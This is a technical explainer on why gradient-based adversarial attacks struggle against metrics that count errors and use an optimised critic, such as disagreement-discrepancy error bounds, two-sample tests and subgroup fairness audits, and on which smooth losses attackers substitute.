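# Attacking metrics built from a zero-one loss and an optimised critic: why gradients fail and which relaxations are used

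## What is being attacked: metrics that use a best critic and count errors

An adversarial attack deliberately changes the data a machine-learning system receives so that the system gives a wrong result. The best-known target is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes. An attacker slightly alters a photograph's pixels, and the classifier names the wrong object. An attacker can instead target the measurements used to judge classifiers, because these also depend on data. For example, a firm may use new, unlabelled photographs alone to estimate how often its model errs on them. Whoever supplies the photographs can try to push that estimate below the true rate.

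Several metrics of this kind count errors, with no credit for near misses, and take the count from a second model, the critic, which the evaluator chooses to make the count as large as possible. Both features hinder the usual gradient-based attacks, because a count has no useful gradient and the critic changes when the data change. When an attack fails, researchers therefore have to ask whether the metric is robust or the attack was too weak.

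### Attacks as constrained optimisation

The attacker starts from an input $x$ and looks for a nearby input $x'$ that makes some objective $J$ as large as possible:

$$\max_{x'} J(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the budget $\varepsilon$ caps each pixel separately. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, every pixel can change by up to 0.03 at the same time. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to a whole data set by letting each point move within its own ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The budget reflects a judgement that a change this small does not alter the correct label.

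Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search inside the ball. The attacker computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the input, takes a small step in the direction that improves the objective, and then projects the result back onto the ball. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the projection moves any coordinate that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the nearest edge of the permitted range. The attacker repeats these steps many times, and each step requires a gradient that exists and is not zero.

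### Zero-one loss, reference model and critic

A classifier for $K$ classes produces $K$ raw scores, called logits, for each input. Its predicted label is the argmax of the logits, the class with the highest score. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, break ties by choosing the lower-numbered class. The zero-one loss compares two labels and equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Its average over a data set is an error rate when one label is the true label, and a disagreement rate when both come from models.

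The reference model, written $h$, is the fixed model under evaluation. The critic, written $f$, comes from a given class of models $\mathcal{F}$, and the evaluator chooses it because it maximises the quantity that the metric reports. For a distribution $D$ of inputs, let

$$\mathrm{dis}_D(h,f) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[h(x) \ne f(x)\right]$$

be the rate at which the two models give different labels. If $y^*$ is the function that assigns every input its true label, then $\mathrm{dis}_D(h,y^*)$ is the error rate of $h$, written $\mathrm{err}_D(h)$.

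### Disagreement discrepancy and the error bound

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used a critic to bound a model's error on data without labels. They distinguish source data $S$, for which the model was trained and for which labels exist, from target data $T$, which the model now meets and which have none. The disagreement discrepancy is the disagreement on the target minus the disagreement on the source:

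$$\Delta(h,f) = \mathrm{dis}_T(h,f) - \mathrm{dis}_S(h,f).$$

It can be negative. Its use comes from a one-line identity. Put the true labelling function in the critic's place and

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) = \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \Delta(h,y^*).$$

The evaluator can measure the source error, but not $\Delta(h,y^*)$, which requires target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy of a critic $f^*$ trained to agree with $h$ on the source and to disagree with it on the target. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

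$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(h) + \widehat{\Delta}(h,f^*) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4 n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\, n_S\, n_T}},$$

where the hats mark averages over held-out samples of sizes $n_S$ and $n_T$. The square root pays for the finite samples and follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expectation.

Suppose the model errs on 5% of source data, and the best critic differs from it on 2% of source and 27% of target data. The discrepancy is 0.25. With 10,000 samples from each side and $\delta = 0.01$, the sampling term is about 0.034, and the bound is roughly 33%. With only 68 target samples, the size of the smallest sets Rosenfeld and Garg used, the sampling term rises to almost 0.19.

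The word "almost" in Rosenfeld and Garg's title refers to the condition on the critic, $\Delta(h,y^*) \le \Delta(h,f^*)$. Nobody can confirm this condition for certain without target labels. Up to the sampling terms, it is equivalent to the bound itself, so confidence in the bound depends on the reasons for believing the condition. Their main reason is that the true labels do not depend on which model someone has trained, whereas the critic is found by searching for disagreement with that model. A reasonably rich class of critics should therefore contain one that makes the model look worse than the true labels do. They use linear critics on either the model's internal features or its logits, and cite earlier evidence that such simple functions on top of a deep network can be accurate under large shifts.

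On eleven image benchmarks this mostly worked. For models trained in ordinary ways, the bound computed from logits held in 98.9% of cases. The bound computed from the full features, which allow a richer class of critics, held in all of them but was much looser, with an average distance from the true error of 0.28, against 0.15 for the logit bound. The logit bound held only 75% of the time for models trained with methods that penalise a network when its features reveal whether an input comes from the source or the target. These methods in effect reduce the discrepancy that any critic can reach. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this weakness from the condition itself.

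The bound also assumes that a single labelling function serves both source and target. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, drop this assumption and obtain the same bound with an extra term, the smallest combined source and target error that any one model in the class can achieve. This term is long-standing in the theory of learning under shift. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) notes that it cannot generally be estimated without test labels. In practice Mishra and Liu set it to zero, as Rosenfeld and Garg implicitly did. Small perturbations that don't change the correct labels satisfy the single-function assumption, so an attack of the kind described above targets the condition about the critic.

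### Why a low discrepancy is dangerous

The critic's discrepancy is added to the bound, so stopping training at a mediocre critic lowers the bound and makes it look more precise. In the example above, suppose the true target error is 25%, so that the true labels have a discrepancy of 0.20. The best critic, at 0.25, gives a valid bound of 33%. A critic that reaches only 0.12 gives a tighter bound of about 20%, which is false because it is below the true error. Marchant and colleagues call such bounds "deceptively tighter". Without target labels, the evaluator cannot tell the two cases apart for certain, because the true maximum is intractable to compute and only the best value found so far is known. Rosenfeld and Garg found some evidence in the training run: a critic restricted to too few features improves much more slowly. They used this pattern to build a "validity score" that needs no target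 labels and roughly tracks how tight the bound is, though they acknowledge that it is far from perfect.

The bound holds even if the critic is not optimal, as long as its discrepancy is larger than that of the true labels. In the example, any discrepancy above 0.20 is enough. A smaller discrepancy can also be intended. Mishra and Liu discourage the critic from disagreeing where source and target data overlap, because a model trained on the source should be about equally accurate on both kinds of data there. This gives tighter bounds that remain reliable in their tests. The critic can fall short because its class is too small, because the optimiser did poorly, or because the smooth loss that replaces the zero-one loss in training favoured a worse critic. Rosenfeld and Garg guard against a bad run by training from several starting points and keeping the critic with the largest discrepancy on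 held-out data.

### The attacker's problem

An attacker wants the situation in the example on purpose: target data on which the model errs often while the bound stays low. Let $T'$ stand for the altered target data and $c$ for the sampling term. The attacker solves

$$\max_{T'} \;\Big[\mathrm{err}_{T'}(h) - \big(\mathrm{err}_S(h) + \Delta_{T'}(h, f^*(T')) + c\big)\Big], \qquad f^*(T') \in \arg\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \Delta_{T'}(h,f),$$

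with every point of $T'$ inside its $\ell_\infty$ ball. If the bracket becomes positive, the true error exceeds the bound. This is a nested problem, because the bound contains a critic fitted to the very data that the attacker is choosing. Each candidate $T'$ has its own best critic, and strictly speaking the attacker cannot score a candidate before finding that critic. Optimisation theory calls this a bilevel problem.

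The argument that made the condition on the critic plausible also no longer holds under attack. Rosenfeld and Garg could argue that nobody had chosen the target data or the true labels with the model in mind, but an attacker chooses the target inputs with both the model and the critic in mind.

For a fixed critic, only two terms of the objective depend on the target data, so the objective reduces to $\mathrm{err}_{T'}(h) - \mathrm{dis}_{T'}(h,f)$. Each of the $n$ target points contributes $1/n$ if the model mislabels it and the critic gives the same wrong label, $-1/n$ if the model is right and the critic differs, and 0 otherwise. The attacker therefore looks for inputs on which the critic repeats the model's errors.

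Marchant and colleagues used this shorter objective to attack Rosenfeld and Garg's bound. It is exact only while the critic is fixed. Once the evaluator retrains the critic on altered data, the critic's disagreement with the model on the source data can also change, and the shorter objective omits that term.

### Other metrics of the same form

Total variation distance measures how different two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of outcomes:

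$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_{B} \big[P(B) - Q(B)\big].$$

Each set $B$ defines a binary critic that labels inputs inside the set "from $P$" and inputs outside it "from $Q$". The distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is therefore the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate of the best such critic, and any other critic gives a smaller difference. The best critic labels an input "from $P$" exactly where $P$ has the higher density. When the two sources are equally common, its error rate is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, a textbook result that *Mimic and Classify* (2018) restates.

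Current evaluation methods use this approach. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) scores language models without using correct answers. A second language model judges whether two responses come from the same system, and its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate is a lower bound on a total variation distance. *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025) presents a metric for models that generate graphs. One variant converts a classifier's score into a yes-or-no answer, using the threshold that maximises the same difference in rates on the fitting data.

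Disagreement discrepancy is a restricted form of total variation. Let $B$ be the set of inputs on which the critic and the reference model disagree. Then $\Delta(h,f)$ is the probability of $B$ under the target minus its probability under the source, so it cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two. A critic free to disagree anywhere would attain that distance. With such a critic, the error bound would be useless for source and target images that do not overlap, because the distance is then 1. Restricting the critic to linear functions keeps the bound informative, but also makes an unproved condition necessary.

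The classifier two-sample test checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) proposes a version that trains a binary classifier on part of the data to tell the samples apart, then counts its correct answers on the rest. Accuracy clearly above one half is evidence of a difference. To make two different samples pass as alike, an attacker has to alter the data so that accuracy falls towards one half. Xu and colleagues describe a later version that replaces the count with the classifier's confidence, which removes the zero-one loss but keeps the fitted critic.

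Fairness audits give the third case, with a subgroup of people in the role of the critic. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, illustrate the need with a classifier that accepts exactly the black men and the white women in a population where race and gender are independent and evenly split. It accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of black people and half of white people, and it accepts no black women. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, point to a real lawsuit of this shape, in which a court refused to let five Black women sue General Motors specifically on behalf of Black women. Kearns and colleagues measure the unfairness towards a subgroup $g$ as its share of the population times the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall one:

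$$\Pr[x \in g]\cdot\big|\Pr[h(x)=1] - \Pr[h(x)=1 \mid x \in g]\big| .$$

For black women in the example this is $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac18$, while for women as a whole it is zero. The audit reports the maximum over all subgroups in some class.

The metric in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) is the largest difference in any subgroup's probability between two distributions, such as the people a model accepts and those it rejects. Němeček and colleagues show that finding this subgroup is equivalent to finding the membership rule, such as "female and over 60", that tells the two distributions apart with the lowest zero-one loss. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes there are up to $3^d$ rules, since a rule can require, exclude or ignore each attribute. They search these rules with mixed-integer optimisation, which handles discrete choices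 directly and needs no gradient.

An auditor can miss the worst subgroup, as an evaluator can miss the best critic, because the search is computationally hard. The classifier then looks fairer than it is, just as a missed critic makes an error bound look tighter. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is as hard as a learning problem with no efficient general solution. Hsu and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, auditing stays hard for subgroups defined by an arbitrary flat boundary even when the data follow a Gaussian distribution, though they give an efficient method for boundaries that pass through the origin. They also warn against treating a solver's failure to find a harmed subgroup as proof of fairness, since commercial solvers gain part of their speed by giving up the guarantee of finding one if it exists.

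### A frozen critic or a re-solved one

How hard each of these metrics is to fool depends on when the evaluator fits the critic. A frozen critic is fitted before the attack and does not change. Xu and colleagues study this case. The statistician fits the two-sample test on a clean pair of training samples, and the attacker then alters one sample of the pair submitted for testing. A re-solved critic is one that the evaluator retrains on the data after the attacker has altered them. Marchant and colleagues include this step by updating the critic after each change to the target training data.

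Each arrangement occurs in practice. The critic is frozen when a monitoring tool trained last year runs on today's data, or when a fixed language model acts as judge in an evaluation. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound requires a re-solved critic, because the evaluator needs target data to train the critic and has only the data that arrived. A fairness auditor who searches for the worst subgroup in the records a company hands over is in the same position.

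The re-solved critic is the harder opponent, at least in principle. For any altered data set $T'$ and any old critic $f_0$,

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \Delta_{T'}(h,f) \;\ge\; \Delta_{T'}(h,f_0),$$

so retraining can only raise the bound, and whatever gap the attacker opened against the frozen critic can only shrink. An attack that moves points to where one particular critic happens to agree with the model may achieve nothing once a new critic finds other places to disagree. Success against a frozen critic is therefore weak evidence that a metric which refits its critic is fragile.

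The inequality assumes that the evaluator finds the true maximum on the same data that the metric uses. Real evaluators train the critic with a smooth loss on one half of the data and measure the discrepancy on the other half. An attacker who controls the training half may steer the new critic to a worse solution than the old one, in which case retraining helps the attack.

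## Why the gradient gives no direction

Projected gradient descent needs a non-zero gradient, which the attacker's objective does not provide. Marchant and colleagues give two reasons: the zero-one loss is not differentiable, and the critic is hard to differentiate through because it is the solution of an optimisation problem. Holding the critic fixed is not enough, because the zero-one loss is still a count with no slope. Replacing the count with a smooth loss fixes that, but the critic can still change abruptly.

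### A count is flat between its jumps

Let $s$ be a two-class model's score for class 1 minus its score for class 0. The model predicts class 1 when $s$ is positive, so if the correct label is 0, the zero-one loss is a step function of $s$ that equals 0 when $s$ is negative and 1 when $s$ is positive. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) notes that the derivative of such a step is zero everywhere except at the origin, where it does not exist. An input with $s = -0.001$ is almost on the boundary and one with $s = -10$ is far from it, but the derivative is zero for both, so the attacker cannot use it to find out which input is easier to push across the boundary or which way to push it.

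Averaging the zero-one loss over a data set still gives a step function. With $n$ target points, a disagreement rate can take only the values $0, 1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$, and it changes only when some point crosses a decision boundary. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) describes the gradients of an error count with respect to a classifier's weights as "zero everywhere they exist". The same is true of gradients with respect to the inputs.

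The zero-one loss has a gradient almost everywhere, but that gradient is zero, so it gives an attacker no direction. This is a bigger problem than the usual complaint that the loss is "non-differentiable", which is true only at the jumps, where an attacker will almost never land exactly. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about algorithms that return a discrete choice, such as the shortest route through a graph.

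Some attackers face this obstacle because they see only labels. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) considers systems that return only their top label. In that setting, a standard attack loss becomes discontinuous, and minimising it directly requires a combinatorial search that is almost impossible for high-dimensional inputs. Someone testing their own metric is better placed because they can usually read the logits of both models. The logits vary continuously with the input, and converting them to labels discards that information.

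### The best critic can jump, and critics can tie

On a finite data set a critic affects the metric only through the labels it gives to the points. The number of possible labelings is finite. For a linear classifier, $N$ points in general position in $D$ dimensions allow

$$2\sum_{d=0}^{D}\binom{N-1}{d}$$

of them, a classical result of Thomas Cover's that He and Little use, and which grows like $N^D$. Fitting the critic amounts to picking the best entry from this list. Vlastelica and colleagues describe how such a choice behaves, with the example of a travelling salesman's shortest tour. A small change in the distances usually leaves the best tour as it was, and on rare occasions alters it drastically.

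The best critic is also seldom unique. Xie, Xue and Roshan point out in *Stochastic coordinate descent for 01 loss and its sensitivity to adversarial attacks* that the zero-one loss can have infinitely many optimal boundaries, because a boundary can be tilted slightly without crossing a data point, which leaves its mistakes unchanged. These tied critics agree on the current data but can disagree about a point the attacker has moved, so the choice between them matters once the attack begins.

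This second obstacle remains even when the metric is continuous. Suppose the evaluator has two critics and the attacker controls a number $z$ between 0 and 1. The first critic scores $1-z$ and the second scores $z$. The metric is the larger score, and the attacker wants to lower it. At $z = 0.2$ the first critic scores higher, so raising $z$ lowers the metric. Above $z = 0.5$ the second critic scores higher, so raising $z$ raises the metric. The slope therefore changes from $-1$ to $+1$ at $z = 0.5$. An attacker who kept the first critic fixed would raise $z$ to 1 and expect a metric of 0, but the metric would be 1 because the evaluator chooses the best critic again.

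The lowest value in this example lies exactly at the tie. This is typical of minimax problems, because pushing down the best critic's score brings it level with the second-best critic's. A successful attack therefore tends to move towards ties, where the conditions for ignoring the critic's movement no longer hold.

### One movable point

Both obstacles appear in a problem with one input dimension. The reference model labels $x$ as 1 when $x > 0$, and a critic labels $x$ as 1 when $x > t$, where the evaluator chooses $t$. The source points are 1 and 2, and the target points are 0.5, 1.5 and $z$. The attacker controls $z$, which must stay positive. Suppose moving $z$ does not change how often the reference model errs, so the attacker only needs to lower the maximised discrepancy.

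Every point is positive, so the reference model labels all five as 1, and the critic disagrees exactly on the points at or below $t$. The discrepancy is

$$\Delta(z,t) = \tfrac13\,\#\{\text{target points} \le t\} \;-\; \tfrac12\,\#\{\text{source points} \le t\}.$$

For $z = 0.9$, the discrepancy is 0 at threshold $t = 0$, then rises to $\tfrac13$ at $t = 0.5$ and $\tfrac23$ at $t = 0.9$. At $t = 1$ the first source point counts against the critic, and the discrepancy drops to $\tfrac16$. It rises to $\tfrac12$ at $t = 1.5$ and returns to 0 at $t = 2$. The maximum is $\tfrac23$, which holds for all $0.9 \le t < 1$. Repeating the calculation for other positions of $z$ gives three cases.

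| Position of $z$ | Maximised discrepancy | Best thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| $0 < z < 1$ | $2/3$ | from the larger of 0.5 and $z$, up to 1 |
| $1 \le z < 2$ | $1/2$ | from the larger of 1.5 and $z$, up to 2 |
| $z \ge 2$ | $1/3$ | from 0.5 up to 1 |

(The upper end of each range of thresholds is excluded.)

The value changes at two points and is constant everywhere else. At $z = 0.9$ the attacker would gain by moving right, but the slope there is zero, as it is at $z = 0.2$ and $z = 1.7$. The best threshold jumps from just below 1 to at least 1.5 as $z$ passes 1, and falls back below 1 as $z$ passes 2. The critics before and after a jump give different labels to points that the attacker has not moved. For example, the critic agrees with the reference model on the source point at 1 and the target point at 1.5 before the threshold's first jump, but disagrees on both after it.

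Removing $z$ produces a tie between very different critics. With only 0.5 and 1.5 as target points, a threshold of 0.75 disagrees with the reference model on half the target and none of the source, while a threshold of 1.75 disagrees on all of the target and half of the source. Both have a discrepancy of $\tfrac12$, so an optimiser may return either, and where an attacker should move a point depends on which one it returns.

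### What a frozen critic gets wrong

Suppose the attacker starts at $z = 0.9$ against one of the best available critics, with $t = 0.95$. If the critic stays frozen, the attacker succeeds as soon as $z$ exceeds 0.95, because the critic then matches the reference model at that point.

| $z$ | Discrepancy with $t$ frozen at 0.95 | Discrepancy after re-solving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $2/3$ | $2/3$ |
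| 0.97 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |
| 1.2 | $1/3$ | $1/2$ |
| 2.1 | $1/3$ | $1/3$ |

Moving $z$ to 1.2 appears to cut the discrepancy from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac13$. When the evaluator refits the critic, the threshold moves into $[1.5, 2)$ and the discrepancy rises to $\tfrac12$, so half of the apparent gain was real. Moving $z$ only to 0.97 gives the same score against the frozen critic but achieves nothing, since a refitted threshold of 0.98 restores the discrepancy to $\tfrac23$. The two columns agree again only when $z$ is at least 2. The frozen critic gives the last three rows the same score, so an attacker who relies on it has no reason to move $z$ past 0.96.

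The size of the error also depends on which of the tied critics the optimiser returned. At $z = 0.6$, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.95 are equally good. If the attacker moves $z$ to 0.9, the discrepancy falls to $\tfrac13$ for the 0.7 threshold but stays at $\tfrac23$ for the 0.95 threshold, which is the correct value after re-optimising the critic.

Refitting the critic also shows that the shorter objective of Marchant and colleagues, which leaves out the source data, can rise when the full discrepancy falls. After $z$ moves from 0.9 to 1.2, a re-solved critic with $t = 1.75$ disagrees with the reference model on all three target points, up from two of the three. By target disagreement alone the move was a mistake, since the rate rose from $\tfrac23$ to 1. The full discrepancy fell because the new critic also disagrees with the reference model on half of the source data.

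### Where the chain rule fails

Write $\theta$ for the critic's parameters, $\theta^*(x')$ for the best parameters once the attacker has chosen the data $x'$, and $J(x', \theta)$ for the attacker's objective. The total derivative has a direct part, through the data, and an indirect part, through the critic:

$$\frac{dJ}{dx'} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial x'}}_{\text{zero, or undefined at a jump}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{zero, or undefined at a jump}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{d\theta^*}{dx'}}_{\text{undefined where the critic leaps; ambiguous at ties}}$$

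For a single loss term $\ell$ that depends on logits $s$, the direct part contains the product $\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial x'}$. The second factor is usually informative because it measures how the logits respond to each pixel. But the zero-one loss makes the first factor zero, so the product is also zero.

In the one-dimensional problem, the last factor is ambiguous. For $z$ between 0.5 and 1, the best thresholds fill the interval from $z$ to 1. If the evaluator picks the midpoint, then $t^* = (z+1)/2$ and $dt^*/dz = \tfrac12$, but a small change in $t$ leaves the count unchanged, so the product is $0 \times \tfrac12 = 0$. If the evaluator instead picks the lowest best threshold, then $t^* = z$ and its derivative is 1, but the moved point lies on the critic's boundary, where neither partial derivative of the count exists. The maximised discrepancy is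 constant in both cases, so its true derivative is zero. The tie-breaking rule therefore determines $dt^*/dz$ and whether the chain rule applies, even though it has no effect on the metric.

In the attack on the error bound, one half of the data trains the critic and the other half measures the discrepancy. Points in the measuring half do not influence the critic, so only the direct part of the gradient applies to them, while points in the training half affect the metric only through the critic, so only the indirect part applies. With zero-one losses, the gradient is zero for both halves, though for different reasons. A smooth loss on the measuring half still gives no direction for the training half unless the attacker also accounts for how the critic changes with its training data.

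### Why the software returns zero without an error

Automatic differentiation, the method by which machine-learning libraries compute gradients, breaks a program into elementary operations and multiplies their derivatives together. It uses each operation's derivative only at the current point, so a jump a short distance away cannot affect the result. *Dimensional Peeking for Low-Variance Gradients in Zeroth-Order Discrete Optimization via Simulation* (2026) states more generally that automatic differentiation alone cannot account for discontinuities.

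An example in the documentation of Softjax, a library of smooth substitutes that Paulus and colleagues wrote for JAX, draws twenty random numbers, counts how many exceed 0.5, and uses JAX to compute the gradient of the count. JAX returns twenty zeros. None of the numbers is exactly 0.5, so these derivatives are correct and JAX raises no error.

The derivative does not exist at a jump, but a library may still return a number. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, where a function has no true gradient and is neither convex nor concave nearby, PyTorch extends the gradient by continuity, choosing arbitrarily if several values are possible. For a step, continuity gives zero, because the slope is zero on both sides. PyTorch stops with an error if the user differentiates a bare comparison, since true-or-false values carry no gradient record. Adding the count to any smooth term, such as a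 penalty on the size of the perturbation, removes the error, but the count then contributes nothing to the gradient.

Keeping the best of several trained critics, as Rosenfeld and Garg do, also contributes no gradient, because in code the selection is an argmax followed by a lookup. The library differentiates through the selected critic and treats the selection as a constant. In the words of the PyTorch documentation, "what you run is what you differentiate", so the gradient does not account for the critics that would have been selected on slightly different data.

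Averaging many automatic derivatives over randomly perturbed inputs does not recover the jump either, since each derivative omits it. For a step function, the average loss over the perturbations has a positive slope near the boundary, but the average of the individual slopes is exactly zero. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) measures this error in a simulated task with a ball and a wall. Near the discontinuities, the averaged derivatives had a large bias, which contributed much more error than random variation did with 1,000 samples.

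An attack whose gradients are all zero leaves every input unchanged and finds no violation of the bound, which looks like robustness. Xie and colleagues suspected that the zero-one loss offers a real benefit. They trained linear image classifiers directly on it and attacked them with adversarial images made using the gradients of a substitute neural network. On two ten-class benchmarks, ordinary linear support vector machines fell to 0% accuracy and the zero-one classifiers to about 10%. They conjecture that the discrete loss and its many solutions made the classifier hard for the substitute to imitate. If so, the experiment shows that one attack had trouble finding a damaging direction, but not that no such direction exists. The remaining accuracy is also no better than guessing among ten classes, and Xie and colleagues call for tests with a stronger attacker.

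### Why small finite differences fail too

An attacker can estimate the slope without derivatives by measuring the metric at two nearby points. For a step of size $\eta$, the estimate is $[V(z+\eta) - V(z)]/\eta$, where $V$ is the maximised discrepancy. From $z = 0.9$, a step of 0.01 leaves $V$ unchanged, so the estimate is zero. From $z = 0.995$, the same step crosses the jump at 1, and the estimate is $-\tfrac16/0.01$, or about $-17$. From $z = 0.9995$, a step of 0.001 gives about $-167$. The estimate is zero almost everywhere, and where it is nonzero, its size depends more on $\eta$ than on $V$.

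Larger steps cross more boundaries. Xie and colleagues, who search over a classifier's weights, found small steps useless because they cross too few. They renormalise the weights to length 1 but change single weights by 100, 10,000 or a million at a time. An attacker who may change each pixel by only a few per cent cannot take such large steps. Random smoothing, which averages the metric itself over many perturbations, gives a usable slope, but a noisy one.

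Finite-difference gradients also take a lot of computation, because they need at least one extra evaluation of the metric for each number in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the critic is re-solved, every evaluation includes training a critic. Vlastelica and colleagues reject finite differences for their discrete solvers because high-dimensional problems would need prohibitively many evaluations.

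### How hard it is to find the best critic exactly

In the one-dimensional problem, the evaluator can find the best critic by trying six thresholds, one for each way of splitting the five points. The gradient is still zero, so exact optimisation would not give the attacker a usable gradient. With more dimensions, the search becomes hard, and neither the evaluator nor the attacker can be sure of the metric's true value.

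For a two-class model, maximising the discrepancy is a classification problem in which each source point has the reference model's label and each target point has the opposite label. The critic's discrepancy is 1 minus the total weight of its mistakes, where a source mistake has weight $1/n_S$ and a target mistake $1/n_T$. At $z = 0.9$ and $t = 0.95$ the critic makes one mistake, on the target point 1.5, so its discrepancy is $1 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$.

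Minimising zero-one mistakes with a linear classifier is NP-hard as the number of dimensions grows, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that, for any constant $\epsilon > 0$, it is also NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on only a fraction $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$ of the examples, even when some simple conjunction of yes-or-no attributes is right on $1-\epsilon$ of them. With source and target samples of equal size, these accuracies correspond to discrepancies of $2\epsilon$ and $1 - 2\epsilon$. So on some data sets, a linear critic can have a discrepancy close to 1, but an efficient search cannot be relied on to find one with a discrepancy much above 0.

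Finding a classifier with close to the lowest possible error can be hard even when the inputs are well behaved. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) study Gaussian inputs with arbitrary labels, and flat boundaries that pass through the origin. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within $1/(\log d)^{1/2+c}$ of the best such boundary's error, where $d$ is the dimension and $c$ is any positive constant. The proof assumes that Learning With Errors, the problem of telling noisy linear equations with a hidden solution from random ones, is hard even for algorithms allowed somewhat less than exponential time.

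The same limit applies to fairness audits. For boundaries through the origin, Hsu and colleagues' method is efficient only at a fixed accuracy, and Huang and Juba rule out an efficient method whose accuracy keeps improving at that rate as the dimension grows. For arbitrary flat boundaries, Hsu and colleagues show that even deciding whether a harmed subgroup exists, without identifying it, is computationally hard.

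Exact methods exist for small problems. He and Little's algorithm takes time of order $N^{D+1}$ for $N$ points in $D$ dimensions. They put its worst case for 150 points in three dimensions at 1.2 seconds, against roughly 317 years for an earlier branch-and-bound method. *Deep-ICE* (He and Miao, 2025) gives an exact algorithm of order $N^{DK+1}$ for two-layer networks with $K$ hidden units, and uses a heuristic to shrink the data set when it is large. For a two-class linear critic with ten inputs and 10,000 data points, the first formula gives on the order of $10^{44}$ operations.

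## Smooth losses for the attacker

An attacker who can read a model's logits can replace the zero-one loss with a smooth function of them and follow that function's gradient. Suppose first that the models stay fixed and only the input changes. If $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the logits at an input with correct label $y$, the margin is

$$m = \max_{j \ne y} z_j - z_y .$$

The zero-one loss is 1 when $m > 0$ and 0 when $m < 0$. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same quantity and counts a tie ($m = 0$) as a successful attack, which rarely matters with real-valued logits.

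### Losses above and below the zero-one loss

Let $p_y = e^{z_y} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ be the softmax probability of the correct class. The usual smooth losses compare with the zero-one loss as follows.

| Loss | Formula | Position relative to the zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (base 2) | $-\log_2 p_y$ | above |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\, 1+m)$ | above |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-m})$ | above when the model is right, below when it errs |
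| Margin | $m$ | below when the model is right, on either side when it errs |
| Hyperbolic tangent | $\tanh(m)$ | below |

Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the zero-one loss because a model that misclassifies an input gives some other class at least as much probability as the correct one, so $p_y$ is at most $\tfrac12$ and $-\log_2 p_y$ is at least 1. Software libraries use the natural logarithm, which gives a minimum of 0.69 at an error, so the bound holds only after dividing by $\log 2$. Dividing by this constant doesn't change which input maximises the loss. Doubling the sigmoid also gives an upper bound, and subtracting 1 from the result gives $\tanh(m/2)$, a lower bound.

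*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) calls the plain margin the "hinge loss", while much of the attack literature calls it the C&W loss, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

### Why a good loss for the defender can mislead the attacker

A defender can limit a classifier's error rate by training it to minimise an upper bound on that rate. If the average base-2 cross-entropy is 0.1, for example, the error rate cannot exceed 10%. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that an upper bound gives an attacker no such guarantee, because the attacker can raise the bound without causing any errors.

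Two vectors of class probabilities illustrate the problem. In a version with seven classes, perturbation A spreads the probability over all the wrong classes, while perturbation B puts it all on one of them.

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the wrong classes | 0.10 each for six | 0.55 for one, 0 for five |
| Cross-entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.92 | 0.80 |
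| Margin | $-1.39$ | $0.20$ |
| Prediction | right | wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A and causes no error. An attacker who maximises the margin chooses B and succeeds.

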